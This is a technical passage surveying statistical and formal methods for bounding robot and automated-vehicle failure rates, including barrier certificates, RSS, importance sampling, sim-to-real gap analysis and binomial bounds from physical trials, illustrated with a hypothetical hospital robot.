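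Position and speed vary continuously, so many tools divide them into cells and treat each cell as one state. Transition probabilities can differ between points in the same cell, so the tool gives each transition a range of probabilities and calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability of success. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. With ten cells per variable, a system with seven variables has ten million states.

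*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes how such tools performed in a friendly annual competition. One problem was to keep an anaesthetised patient's drug levels within limits for ten steps. From the best starting cell, one tool proved a success probability of at least 99.98%. Averaged over all starting cells, the lower bound was 34% and the upper bound about 100%, so the calculation had hardly narrowed down the answer for a typical starting state.

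### The largest systems

The same tool ran for about 30 hours on a model of a vehicle with seven state variables and could guarantee only a success probability of zero, because none of the cells into which it divided the state space lay entirely inside the target region. On a seven-variable model of a building's heating, it used 4.9 million cells and could guarantee only a probability below 1 in 10 billion that a room would stay within half a degree of 20°C. Another tool reduced the building model to two variables, allowed for the error this introduced, and took 71 seconds to guarantee a probability of about 97% from the best starting state. The two tools may not have analysed quite the same model, because Abate and colleagues report that implementers were confused about which equations were correct.

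In November 2026, Mazouz and colleagues published a proof that a quadrotor drone with eight state variables reaches its target within 20 steps, without first entering an unsafe state, with probability at least 95.2%. Designing the controller together with the certificate raised the bound to 97.8%. The older method of solving for every step at once ran out of memory on a machine with 128 gigabytes.

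The table gives selected results. Its bounds for the aircraft and the quadrotor are for a controller fixed in advance. Designing the controller as well took 25 minutes and raised the aircraft's bound to 98.5%. "Success" means reaching a target safely in some rows and staying within limits in others, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

| System | State variables | Proved probability of success | Computing time | Source |
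|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 99.9999% | 2 minutes | Badings and colleagues |
| Triple integrator, a simple test system | 3 | 99.9999% | 8 minutes | Badings and colleagues |
| Aircraft | 3 | 95.6% over 20 steps | 11 minutes | Mazouz and colleagues |
| Unicycle | 4 | 82% over 50 steps | 46 minutes | *Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* |
| Building, reduced to 2 variables | 7 | about 97% over 6 steps | 71 seconds | Abate and colleagues |
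| Vehicle | 7 | 0% | 30 hours | Abate and colleagues |
| Quadrotor | 8 | 95.2% over 20 steps | — | Mazouz and colleagues |

These bounds are strict enough to be useful for the smallest systems. A failure probability of one in a million per run is a thousand times lower than the hospital's limit per trip. The quadrotor's 4.8% is 48 times higher than that limit, although it counts late arrivals as failures. It also covers only 20 steps, which would take a fifth of a second if each step lasted a hundredth of a second, as in a related drone model by Mazouz and colleagues.

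Some special structures allow larger models. The competition's list includes a chain of simple linear equations with 50 variables, but its 2025 report describes two tools running on this problem, and they used versions with two and three variables.

### The scenario approach

An engineer who cannot write down the probabilities but can draw samples can use the scenario approach. The engineer collects N independent scenarios and picks the best design that is safe in all of them. For example, to choose the distance at which its robot starts to brake, the hospital could examine 2,995 encounters and take the shortest distance that would have prevented contact in every one.

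This design might fail in new encounters, and the chance that it fails in too many of them has a known limit. If the design has d adjustable numbers, the probability that it is unsafe in more than a share ε of new scenarios is at most

Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed from i = 0 to d − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios out of N. The confidence is 1 minus this sum. The formula requires a convex design problem, which roughly means that any blend of two acceptable designs is also acceptable.

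With one design variable, the formula reduces to (1 − ε)^N. This matches the confidence of 1 − (1 − ε)^N that He and colleagues give for a single safety measure, and it is the same as the zero-failure rule. The hospital can be 95% confident that its braking distance will fail in at most 1 in 1,000 encounters. A design with more variables can fit the sampled scenarios more closely, so it needs a larger sample. For the same ε and confidence, five variables require about 9,150 scenarios, ten require 15,700 and a hundred require 117,000. A neural network with a million weights would need roughly a billion, but the formula would not apply to it because its training problem is not convex.

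He and colleagues describe how researchers use such samples to construct barrier functions, checking the inequalities only in the sampled scenarios. This avoids searching every state, but the samples must come from the conditions in which the robot will work. Engineers often take them from a simulator, which introduces the simulator's errors.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A proof can also cover a whole car if the guarantee is weaker. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. The rules state as formulas common-sense duties such as not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly. A car that obeys them will not cause a crash if the paper's stated assumptions hold.

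For a car following another, the minimum safe distance is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2c),

or zero if this is negative. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car accelerates by at most a, and afterwards it brakes by at least b. The front car brakes by at most c. The first three terms are the farthest the rear car could travel before stopping, and the last is the shortest distance in which the front car could stop.

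The proof is by induction. While the distance is safe, the cars cannot be touching. As soon as it becomes unsafe, the rear car must respond within ρ and then brake by at least b. The formula guarantees that the rear car will stop or regain a safe distance without hitting the car in front. It is then safe again, and the same argument applies the next time the distance becomes unsafe.

For two cars travelling at 20 metres per second, with a response time of half a second and values of 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared for a, b and c, the safe distance is 40.4 metres. If the front car can brake at 10 metres per second squared, the rear car needs 45.4 metres, so at 40.4 metres it may hit the front car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails in such a case. Assuming unlimited braking by the front car would remove the problem, but the rear car would then have to treat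 every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and the required distance would rise to 65.4 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose reasonable values.

RSS does not bound the number of crashes, because other people can cause them. A car surrounded by traffic on a motorway cannot prevent a neighbour from swerving into it. Its own sensors might also miss a vehicle. Leaving aside faults in the car's hardware and software,

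P(crash) ≤ P(someone breaks an assumption) + P(dangerous sensing error).

The proof does not give either probability on the right-hand side. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with sensing separately. They aim for a fatality probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour using only about 100,000 hours of recorded driving by combining independent sensing systems, but heavy rain could blind several at once.

The forum post *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* defends building on RSS in this way. It proposes a verified operating-system kernel, sensors with known failure rates, and simple verified code that blocks any neural network command that would break the RSS rules. The post accepts that the guarantee does not cover a pedestrian who jumps in front of the car, and argues that safe driving has never meant that nobody can hit you. That standard is sensible for assigning blame, but residual risk includes injuries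 regardless of fault, so a company that wants to prove a low crash rate still has to measure how often pedestrians jump out.

### A test on a live freeway

A control barrier function is related to a barrier certificate but is used while the machine is running. It overrides the controller's commands when they would take the machine out of a safe set of states. In theory, a machine that starts inside the set never leaves it. In an early test, Gunter, Nice and colleagues fitted a Toyota RAV4 with a deliberately unsafe controller that only held a constant speed, and relied on a control barrier function to keep a minimum time gap to the car ahead.

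Gunter, Nice and colleagues (2025), in *Can control barrier functions keep automated vehicles safe in live freeway traffic?*, collected 1.17 hours of data from an automated car in congested freeway traffic. The car left the safe set, falling up to 3.4 metres short of the required gap, although 90% of the violations were under 2 metres. Larger shortfalls occurred when other drivers merged into the gap. When a merge left the car more than 5 metres short, it was moving back towards the safe set over 98% of the time. The smallest gap was 11.7 metres, and the car never came close to a collision.

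Gunter and colleagues suspect that the car braked less than the barrier function commanded because of errors in their model of the vehicle. The safety margin was large enough to absorb the difference, but the theorem's central guarantee still failed during a test of only 1.17 hours. The test was also too short to show that collisions are rare, since 1.17 hours without one gives a 95% upper bound of about 2.6 collisions per hour.

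### If the model is wrong

He and colleagues' objection that explicit models can leave out unusual cases applies to all of these proofs. A bound can also be sensitive to the probabilities assumed in the model. In the corridor example, if visitors drift towards the robot with probability 0.3 instead of 0.2, the true limit on the probability of contact is (3/7)⁵, or 1 in 69, rather than 1 in 1,024. Checking the original proof again would not reveal the problem, because the proof contains no mistake.

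One reply is to learn the model from data. *LUCID* (2025) constructs certificates from observed movements without assuming equations, and its examples include a car with a neural-network controller overtaking another vehicle. In two other tests, it used 1,000 samples and certified safety for five steps. The guarantee in those two tests applies only to the distribution of the observed data, and the data may contain none of the rare movements that cause collisions.

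Engineers can also prove the bound for a range of models. The certificate (3/7)^k works for every drift probability up to 0.3, so the hospital would not need to know the exact value. But the robot would have to start 90 centimetres from the visitor, instead of 50, to keep the bound below 1 in 1,000. In a narrow corridor, it might have to stop and wait for everyone to pass.

### If the bound is too loose

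He and colleagues also object to that extra caution. For example, some methods prove that a system will probably stay within a certain set of states, and then treat every state outside it as unsafe, including many that are harmless.

Better methods have partly answered this. Using a separate function for each step raised the aircraft's proved success probability from 8.6% to 95.6% without changing the aircraft. *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles* also compares its bounds with simulations of the same models and finds them very close, so the bounds in those cases could be tightened little further. Another answer, which He and colleagues themselves propose, is to prove safety only in a limited region and use statistics elsewhere.

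A faster solver can only remove the looseness in a bound that comes from the calculation. If the hospital knows only that visitors drift towards the robot with a probability between 0.2 and 0.3, no algorithm can justify a starting distance of 50 centimetres, because narrowing that range requires observing the visitors.

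## Bounds estimated by simulation

A simulator can run a machine that is too complicated for a proof, including its neural networks, through millions of trips without hurting anyone. Testers can then count the failures and calculate an upper confidence bound on the failure rate, as they would for real trips. Researchers have cut the number of simulated trips needed by factors of thousands. They have made much less progress in showing that a simulated failure rate also holds for the real machine.

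### Why plain simulation is slow

Monte Carlo simulation, the simplest method, draws trips at random with the frequencies they have in normal use and reports the share that fail. If the true failure rate is p and the tester runs n independent trips, the typical error, as a fraction of p, is

√((1 − p)/(np)).

For small p, this is about 1 divided by the square root of the expected number of failures.

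| Failure rate | Expected failures in a million trips | Relative error after a million trips | Trips for a relative error of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1,000 | 3% | 100,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | 316% | 1 billion |

If the failure rate is 10⁻⁷ per trip, a million trips would contain no failures 90% of the time. Detailed simulations are also slow. *TeraSim* (2025), which tested the open-source driving software Autoware in simulated traffic, needed 936 hours on several 36-core cloud servers to run about 6,000 episodes. At that pace, a billion episodes would take about 18,000 years.

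The zero-failure rule requires fewer trips, since 30 million without a failure would put the rate below 10⁻⁷ with 95% confidence. That is still far too many for a simulator this slow, and testers who see no failures learn nothing about what causes them.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous scenarios more common in the test and then corrects for the change. If a scenario x has probability P(x) in normal use and q(x) in the test, each failure counts with a weight w(x) = P(x)/q(x), and the estimate is

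failure rate ≈ (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ) w(xᵢ).

Suppose the hospital robot's only collisions happen when a child runs out from behind a trolley. This occurs on 1 trip in 10,000, and the robot hits the child 1 time in 100, so the collision rate is 1 in a million. Plain simulation would need 100 million trips for a relative error of 10%. Testers could instead make a child run out on half of the simulated trips, which gives each of those trips a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 20,000 trips they would expect 10,000 children and 100 collisions, so the estimate would be

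100 × 0.0002 / 20,000 = 10⁻⁶.

The relative error is again about 10%, with one five-thousandth as many trips.

The estimate is right on average only if the test can produce every kind of failure that occurs in normal use. If the robot also slides into someone on a wet floor once in 100,000 trips, but the testers left out wet floors, the true collision rate is 11 times the estimate. The error bar is still small because it doesn't account for the omitted failures.

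Including wet floors very rarely is hardly better than leaving them out. If the test produces these collisions at a hundredth of their natural rate, each one has a weight of 100. A test of 20,000 trips has a 99.8% chance of containing none, which leaves the estimate at about 10⁻⁶, and a 0.2% chance of containing one, which raises it to 0.005. The estimate is correct on average, but the testers will probably run the test only once.

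*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) proposes measuring this weakness directly with a "coverage" score, which shows how much of the variety of true failures the generated failures capture. But testers need a representative sample of true failures to calculate the score, and they use importance sampling because they don't have one.

### Splitting

He and colleagues also mention splitting, which breaks a rare failure into a chain of more likely steps. Suppose the gap between the robot and a visitor must shrink through six levels before they touch, and a trip that reaches one level has a 1 in 10 chance of reaching the next. The simulator starts 1,000 trips and saves the state of the hundred or so that reach the first level. It then starts 1,000 new trips from those saved states, with fresh random events, and repeats this at each level. Multiplying the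 shares of trips that succeeded in the six rounds gives an estimate of about 10⁻⁶. If the rounds were independent, the relative error would be about 23% after 6,000 partial trips. Plain simulation would need 18.5 million complete trips to reach the same error.

This works only if trips that reach each level are more likely than others to end in failure. Some collisions might begin with a software fault while the robot is still far from anyone. Trips with small gaps are no more likely to contain that fault, so a simulator that copies those trips would usually miss it.

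### Extreme value theory

Analysts can also extrapolate from near misses to accidents that have not yet happened. For cars, He and colleagues describe using post-encroachment time, the interval between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. A value below zero indicates a crash. Under certain conditions, the most extreme values in large samples follow a family of curves called the generalised extreme value distributions. An analyst fits one of these curves to the shortest intervals and uses it to calculate the probability of a crash.

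The result depends heavily on a shape parameter ξ, which controls how fast the tail of the curve falls. Suppose the hospital records the robot's smallest gap to any visitor each day, and the fitted curve has its centre at 50 centimetres and a scale of 5. If ξ is 0, the probability of contact on a given day is about 1 in 22,000. If ξ is 0.1, it is about 1 in 1,000, and if ξ is −0.1, contact is impossible. It would be very hard to distinguish these curves using only a few months of records.

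He and colleagues caution that the theory's assumptions often fail in practice and that errors in the fitted parameters add to the problem. A good fit can also mislead if collisions have different causes from near misses. For example, if the robot passes close to people because corridors are crowded but hits them because a sensor fails, the daily gaps contain little information about collisions.

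### Training virtual traffic to cause crashes

Importance sampling becomes unstable on long drives, because a drive's weight is the product of the weights of every move the surrounding cars make. If the weights of 100 independent moves each had a mean of 1 and a mean square of 1.1, their product would have a mean square of about 14,000, and a handful of drives would dominate the estimate.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, keep most of these weights at 1 by letting the virtual cars drive normally most of the time. A neural network controls when one of them does something dangerous, such as cutting in, and with what probability. The network learns by reinforcement learning, which adjusts its behaviour to increase a reward. The reward penalises crashes with large weights, because they make the estimate noisy. Uneventful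 time steps would make it harder to learn from the useful ones, so the method deletes them from the training data and joins up the rest. On a two-lane highway, this removed 99.78% of the time steps.

The table shows how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30% with 90% confidence. In normal traffic, that precision requires observing about 30 crashes.

| Test | Tests in normal traffic | Tests in trained traffic | Speed-up |
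|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car, two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated car, three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated car, German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car, highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

For the two-lane highway, Feng and colleagues checked the method against 234 million simulated drives in normal traffic. The crash rate was 1.58 × 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to about 37 crashes, so the check was not very precise. The trained traffic caused crashes on 0.3% of drives, about 20,000 times as often. After weighting, the two estimates agreed within their margins of error, including for different types of crash and speeds of impact. The finished test underestimated the crash rate when the network collected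 its training data with the same policy it was learning.

The real car was a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware on two test tracks in Michigan. The road and the car's brakes, steering and computers were real, but every other vehicle was virtual, so the tests included the car's physical responses, which an ordinary simulator has to approximate. The tests did not check whether the car's sensors would detect a real car cutting in, or whether the virtual drivers behaved like real ones. Feng and colleagues treat results from their simulated normal traffic as representative of the real world because they built the simulation from recorded driving. They modelled moving vehicles and road layouts but left conditions such as weather for later work.

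*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent testers, without needing access to a car's software, use such traffic to estimate its crash rate before large-scale deployment. The testers would also put the car through basic manoeuvres resembling a driving test. One reason for the basic test is a study the paper cites, in which over 90% of automated vehicles' crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Hostile virtual drivers do little to speed up the search for such failures.

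### A guaranteed bound from targeted tests

Error bars on weighted estimates usually rely on a large-sample approximation, which can be badly wrong if the tests have missed a few heavily weighted failures. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper bound that holds for any number of tests. The method starts with a set of conditions that are safe according to a simplified model, then uses a more detailed simulator to measure how often the machine fails from those conditions.

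Their program first searches for failures using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the outcome at untested points and how uncertain each prediction is. It usually picks the point with the lowest value of

|m − 0.5| − κσ,

where m is the predicted outcome (0 for safe, 1 for failure), σ is the uncertainty and κ sets how much uncertainty counts. This favours points near the predicted boundary between safety and failure, and points the program knows little about. Now and then it picks a point at random, in case it has overlooked a region. It then draws a simple shape around the predicted failures.

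For certification, the program draws a share α of its tests from inside this shape and the rest from normal conditions. Every scenario then appears in the test with at least 1 − α times its normal frequency, so no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α). A weight of 100, like that of the wet-floor collisions, would require α to be at least 0.99.

Let N be the number of tests, Z̄ the average weighted result and V the variance of the weighted results. With probability at least 1 − β, the failure rate in the simulator is at most

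Z̄ + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)).

This is an empirical Bernstein bound, which uses the variance observed in the tests. If the search has found the failures, the weighted results vary little and the middle term is small. The last term allows for failures that the tests missed by chance.

That allowance limits how much testing the method can save. At 95% confidence with α at 0.5, the last term is about 17/N even if no test fails. A bound of 1 in a million would take more than 17 million simulations, compared with 3 million under the zero-failure rule. The speed-ups that Feng and colleagues report apply to estimates, and a tester who wanted this kind of guarantee for a very rare failure would not get them.

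Dietrich and colleagues tested the method on failures that were not especially rare. In their cruise-control example, a car must brake behind another without hitting it. The set of starting conditions treated as safe was based on braking at 8 metres per second squared, but the cars in the test braked at only 3. A reference run of 100 million ordinary simulations put the failure rate at 0.845%, with the failures concentrated near the edge of the set. The gap between the new bound and this rate shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of tests, so 100 times as many tests made the gap about 100 times smaller. With a standard bound from ordinary sampling, the gap would shrink only about tenfold. The tests drew starting conditions evenly from the set, so 0.845% is not an estimate of how often cars would collide in real traffic.

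The other example was a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables. It had to stay above 0.92 metres after the first second and below 1.5 metres throughout a five-second flight. The failure rate was about 1.37%. With a million simulations and 99.9999% confidence, the new bound was 1.38% and the standard one 1.43%. The search had missed some failures, and Dietrich and colleagues drew only 15% of the tests from the targeted region.

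DNV, where one co-author is a researcher, calls such guarantees conditional because they require a simulator that reflects the real system well enough and a realistic choice of normal operating conditions.

### What a simulated rate implies about the real one

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. If this distance between simulated and real scenarios is d, then

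real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + d.

Suppose the simulated rate is 10⁻⁷ and the simulator is remarkably accurate, with d equal to 10⁻⁴. The inequality then guarantees only that the real rate is at most 0.0001001, about a thousand times the simulated rate. No better guarantee is possible without further assumptions, because a million real trips could include 100 of a kind that the simulator never produces, and all 100 could end in a collision.

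More simulation would not reduce d, just as it did not reduce the model errors in Theorem 1. *Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026), a study of robots that catch objects, makes the same point.

Using data to show that d is below 10⁻⁷ would take the hospital about as many real trips as showing directly that the collision rate is below 10⁻⁷. Its real trips could match the simulator exactly, except that on 1 trip in 10 million something happens that the simulator never produces, and the robot hits someone. Until such a trip occurs, the data look just as they would if the simulator were perfect. If a perfect simulator would pass a test, this one will therefore probably pass too, unless the data include one of these trips. A 95% chance of including one takes about 30 million real trips. With that many trips and no collisions, the hospital could show that the collision rate is below 10⁻⁷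 without using a simulator.

This is also an easy case, because a collision is unmistakable. Detecting many small differences spread across complicated scenarios would usually take even more data. Methods that certify a small gap with less real-world data must therefore make assumptions about how the simulator can be wrong.

### Density ratios

He and colleagues' suggestion for the surroundings, comparing how common each scenario is in reality and in simulation, is known as density-ratio estimation. Engineers can train a classifier to tell real scenarios from simulated ones. If the training data contain equal numbers of both and the classifier is perfect, its estimated probability C that a scenario is real gives

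real density / simulated density = C/(1 − C).

A value of 0.8 means that the scenario is four times as common in reality as in simulation. Weighting each simulated collision by its ratio would then give the real collision rate.

Machine-learning researchers already use this technique. *Learning robust driving policies without online exploration* (2021) uses it to estimate from recorded data how drivers choose their actions, and *DexDICE* (2026) uses it to train robots from demonstrations. A moderately inaccurate ratio is acceptable for these purposes because most of the data come from ordinary situations.

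A safety bound requires accurate ratios for collisions. If the robot hits someone once in a million trips, 10,000 real trips will almost certainly contain no collision, so the classifier has to estimate the ratio for collisions without a real example. Small errors in the classifier's output also change the ratio more when the output is close to 1. An output of 0.99 means that the scenario is 99 times as common in reality as in simulation, and 0.999 means 999 times.

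### Comparing the machine step by step

Another way to measure the gap between a real machine and its model is to start both from the same state, give them the same command and compare the results. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) does this N times and records the largest difference. With confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N, the gap is no larger than this for at least a share 1 − ε of the states and commands from which the testers sampled.

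A robot takes many steps per trip, so comparisons accumulate quickly, but each trip also has more chances for an error. If a trip has 1,000 steps and the hospital wants the limit to fail on at most 1 in 10 million trips, ε must be about 10⁻¹⁰. That takes 30 billion comparisons, or 30 million trips. The comparisons must also be independent and come from the conditions the robot will meet in use.

Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, let the size of the gap between simulation and reality vary with the machine's state and the command. They sample states densely enough that every possible state is close to a sampled one, and repeat each simulation to average out the noise. They assume that the noise has limited variance and that the gap changes only gradually between neighbouring states. The second assumption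 lets them cover the states they did not sample, but it may not hold when a robot's wheel meets a step or its hand touches a cup, because the robot's response can change abruptly.

Ignoring the noise can be dangerous. Sangeerth and colleagues simulated a small wheeled robot 1,000 times with a controller designed by an earlier method that ignored it, and the robot collided in 44 runs. However, their guarantee concerns the difference between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator. They assume that the simulator is close to reality, which is what a hospital would most want them to prove.

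*SPiDR* (2025) uses many simulators with randomly varied physics. Where the simulators' predictions differ more, it allows for a larger gap between simulation and reality. This is sensible if the real machine behaves like some mixture of the simulated ones. But if every simulator models a dry floor, their predictions could agree and still be wrong for a wet one.

An assessor can also assume a limit on the sim-to-real gap. The resulting bound is valid only if that limit is correct, and a more cautious limit loosens the bound, as Chen and Weng (2026) note in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*. Their own method combines simulation with robot trials.

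### What researchers measure in practice

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulated and physical tests of automated driving. About three quarters tried to reduce the gap. Nearly all reported some measurement or validation, but only 61 used measures from more than one of four groups: sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. More realistic camera images do not necessarily make a car's simulated crashes more like its real ones. Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that using real recordings or hardware does not by itself show that simulated and physical tests would give the same verdict.

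A bound estimated in simulation can be too low if the simulator is easier than reality. If the simulator is harder than reality, the bound remains safe, but engineers waste time on failures that would never happen. In *TeraSim*, Autoware crashed 4.16 times per thousand miles, about 2,000 times the rate the study gives for an average human driver. This happened even though the simulator supplied the exact position of every other road user and the colour of the traffic lights. The result is strong evidence that the planning software was not ready, but a good result from the same test would not have shown that a car relying on its own cameras was safe.

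### Learned world models

Learned world models are one candidate for the generative simulators that He and colleagues want. These neural networks predict what a robot will see after each action, often as video. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether world models can predict how often different policies, the learned programs that choose a robot's actions, will succeed at tasks such as putting a banana in a box.

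The predictions are often good enough to rank policies. In *PrimeSim* (2026), the success rates of eight policies in the world model differed from those in a conventional simulator by an average of 2.8 percentage points, and the ranking was identical. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compares predictions with results on real robots, using six policies with 90 sessions each, and finds a correlation of 0.983. Jeon and Ye (2026), in *RoboWorld*, report a correlation of 0.989 with results on real robots. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) treats this kind of agreement as the main measure of how well a world model evaluates policies.

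However, a high correlation can't support a safety bound. If three policies failed on 20%, 40% and 60% of real attempts and the world model predicted 10%, 20% and 30%, the correlation would be 1 even though every prediction was half the true rate. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2025) proposes using the probability that the real success rate exceeds a threshold, given the simulated rate. This is closer to what a regulator needs, but the paper leaves measuring it to future experiments.

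World models also tend to be too optimistic. Both models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks easier than in reality, and in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), policies scored slightly higher in the model than on real robots. According to *DreamTrue* (2026), existing models sometimes show a robot completing a task after a failed grasp. Its additional training reduced the average error in success rates, measured against a conventional simulator, from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points and almost eliminated the overall bias. But a second world model tested in *PrimeSim* underrated the three best policies by 12 to 18 points.

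These errors are much larger than the failure rates that matter for safety. The hospital's limit is 0.1% of trips, and an average error of 2.8 percentage points is 28 times that. The real trials used for comparison are also too few to check a low failure rate. Even 90 real sessions without a failure would leave a 95% upper bound of 3.3%, and *Persistent Robot World Models* used only five real attempts per task and policy. On individual attempts, the best system in *WorldLine* (2026) distinguished success from failure with 74% accuracy. If it misjudged 26% of successes, it would report about 260 false failures for every real failure on a robot that fails once in a thousand attempts.

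The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that agreement between simulated and real results depends on which policies the researchers tested. A new policy may reach situations the world model has not learned, or exploit an error in it. This is a particular risk for He and colleagues' plan to train a machine on simulated failures and then prove a lower threshold. If the same world model were used for both training and testing, the machine could learn to avoid collisions in ways that only work in that model. Its simulated failure rate would fall while its real one stayed the same, and only trials on the physical robot would reveal the difference.

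## Bounds from trials of physical robots

Testing on the real robot avoids a simulator's errors, but it is slow because someone usually has to put the objects back after every attempt. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) note that researchers often run only 10 to 60 trials of a learned policy in each setting. Even 60 trials without a failure leave an upper bound of 4.9% on the failure rate.

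### The exact binomial bound

The Clopper-Pearson bound extends the zero-failure rule to any number of failures. Suppose a robot arm drops 2 items in 50 attempts. For each possible failure rate q, the tester calculates how likely an arm with that rate would be to drop 2 items or fewer:

(1 − q)^50 + 50q(1 − q)^49 + 1,225q²(1 − q)^48.

If q is 4%, this probability is 68%, so the result would be unsurprising. The probability falls to 5% when q is 12.1%. The tester rules out every higher rate, which makes 12.1% the 95% upper bound, three times the observed rate. A two-sided 95% interval splits the permitted error between its two ends and runs from 0.5% to 13.7%. Like the zero-failure rule, the calculation assumes that trials are independent and the probability of failure is constant.

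The threshold that He and colleagues quote for robots that handle objects is 10⁻⁴ failures per item, about 1,200 times lower than 12.1%. Showing that an arm meets it requires handling 29,956 items without a drop, or about 63,000 with two drops. A warehouse arm that moves 600 items an hour could handle 29,956 in 50 hours, so direct testing is practical for such an arm if it is that reliable. In a laboratory where each trial takes two minutes to reset, the same test would take 1,000 hours.

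### What published trials have found

Published failure rates are mostly a few percent or more. In *A Robust Visual Grasping Method for Robots in Cluttered and Stacked Scenes*, a robot succeeded in 193 of 200 grasps. The robot in *A Multi-Task Grasp Detection Network Based on Global Channel–Spatial Attention Mechanism* succeeded in 76 of 80 grasps. In *A comparison of visual and auditory EEG interfaces*, people directed a robot through brain signals, and the robot's learned policy completed 65% of 504 subtasks, such as opening a drawer or picking up a spoon. Snyder and colleagues tested policies that fold towels and vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The table adds a 95% upper bound to each result.

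| Task | Failures | Observed rate | Upper bound | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping from clutter | 7 of 200 | 3.5% | 6.5% | *A Robust Visual Grasping Method for Robots in Cluttered and Stacked Scenes* |
| Grasping tools and household objects | 4 of 80 | 5% | 11.1% | *A Multi-Task Grasp Detection Network Based on Global Channel–Spatial Attention Mechanism* |
| Folding a towel, better policy | 4 of 50 | 8% | 17.4% | Snyder and colleagues |
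| Putting a carrot on a plate, better policy | 24 of 100 | 24% | 32% | Snyder and colleagues |
| Drawer and pick-up subtasks | about 176 of 504 | 35% | 39% | *A comparison of visual and auditory EEG interfaces* |

These are all rates of task failure, and none of the trials measured harm to people. In the test with tools, the gripper had to reach the object without a collision, but a collision would have counted the same as a harmless miss. In the brain-signal experiment, some tasks failed because the arm's planned path came too close to an obstacle and triggered an automatic safety stop, which worked as intended. A robot can also bump into someone and still fold the towel, so a bound on task failures does not necessarily bound injuries.

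Buyers may tolerate fairly frequent task failures. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reports that food-service operators typically expect more than 95% reliability before committing to long-term use, while one two-armed food-assembly system reached 75%. Longer tasks require each action to be more reliable. A robot that takes ten actions a minute, each 99% reliable, would get through an hour without a failure 0.2% of the time, according to *Demonstrating Mobile Manipulation in the Wild* (2024). If each action failed at a rate of 10⁻⁴, the robot would get through the hour 94% of the time.

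In trials of humanoids, a failure can also destroy the robot. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), a thesis, reports no failures in repeated tests of approaching and opening a door, but says the system is still not 100% reliable. The tests left out walking through the doorway, which was less reliable and could have damaged the robot beyond repair. The thesis also notes that DoorMan, a learned system, has a published success rate of 83% but no published number of attempts. The upper bound on DoorMan's failure rate would be 58% if it succeeded in 5 of 6 attempts, and 24% if it succeeded in 83 of 100.

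### Bounding the severity of failures

*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) gives bounds for measured quantities as well as for failure rates. A hospital, for example, may care more about how hard its robot touches patients than about whether it ever touches them. The paper's experiments used simulated robots, but the same formulas apply to repeated trials of a physical robot.

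The simplest of these bounds is on a percentile of the contact force. Suppose the hospital stages 59 contacts with a padded dummy and the greatest force is 120 newtons. The chance that all 59 forces fall below the true 95th percentile is 0.95^59, or just under 5%. The hospital can therefore be 95% confident that at least 95% of such contacts stay at or below 120 newtons, which is within the 140-newton limit for a person's chest. The remaining 5% could be much harder. To bound the average force in the worst 5% of contacts, the hospital must also know the greatest force the robot can exert, because very rare, violent contacts could otherwise raise that average without limit.

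*How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) applies similar statistics to policies that learn by imitating people. It derives a worst-case bound on the whole distribution of a robot's performance in a new environment from a small number of trials there. Testers need new trials for every environment that differs in ways that affect performance.

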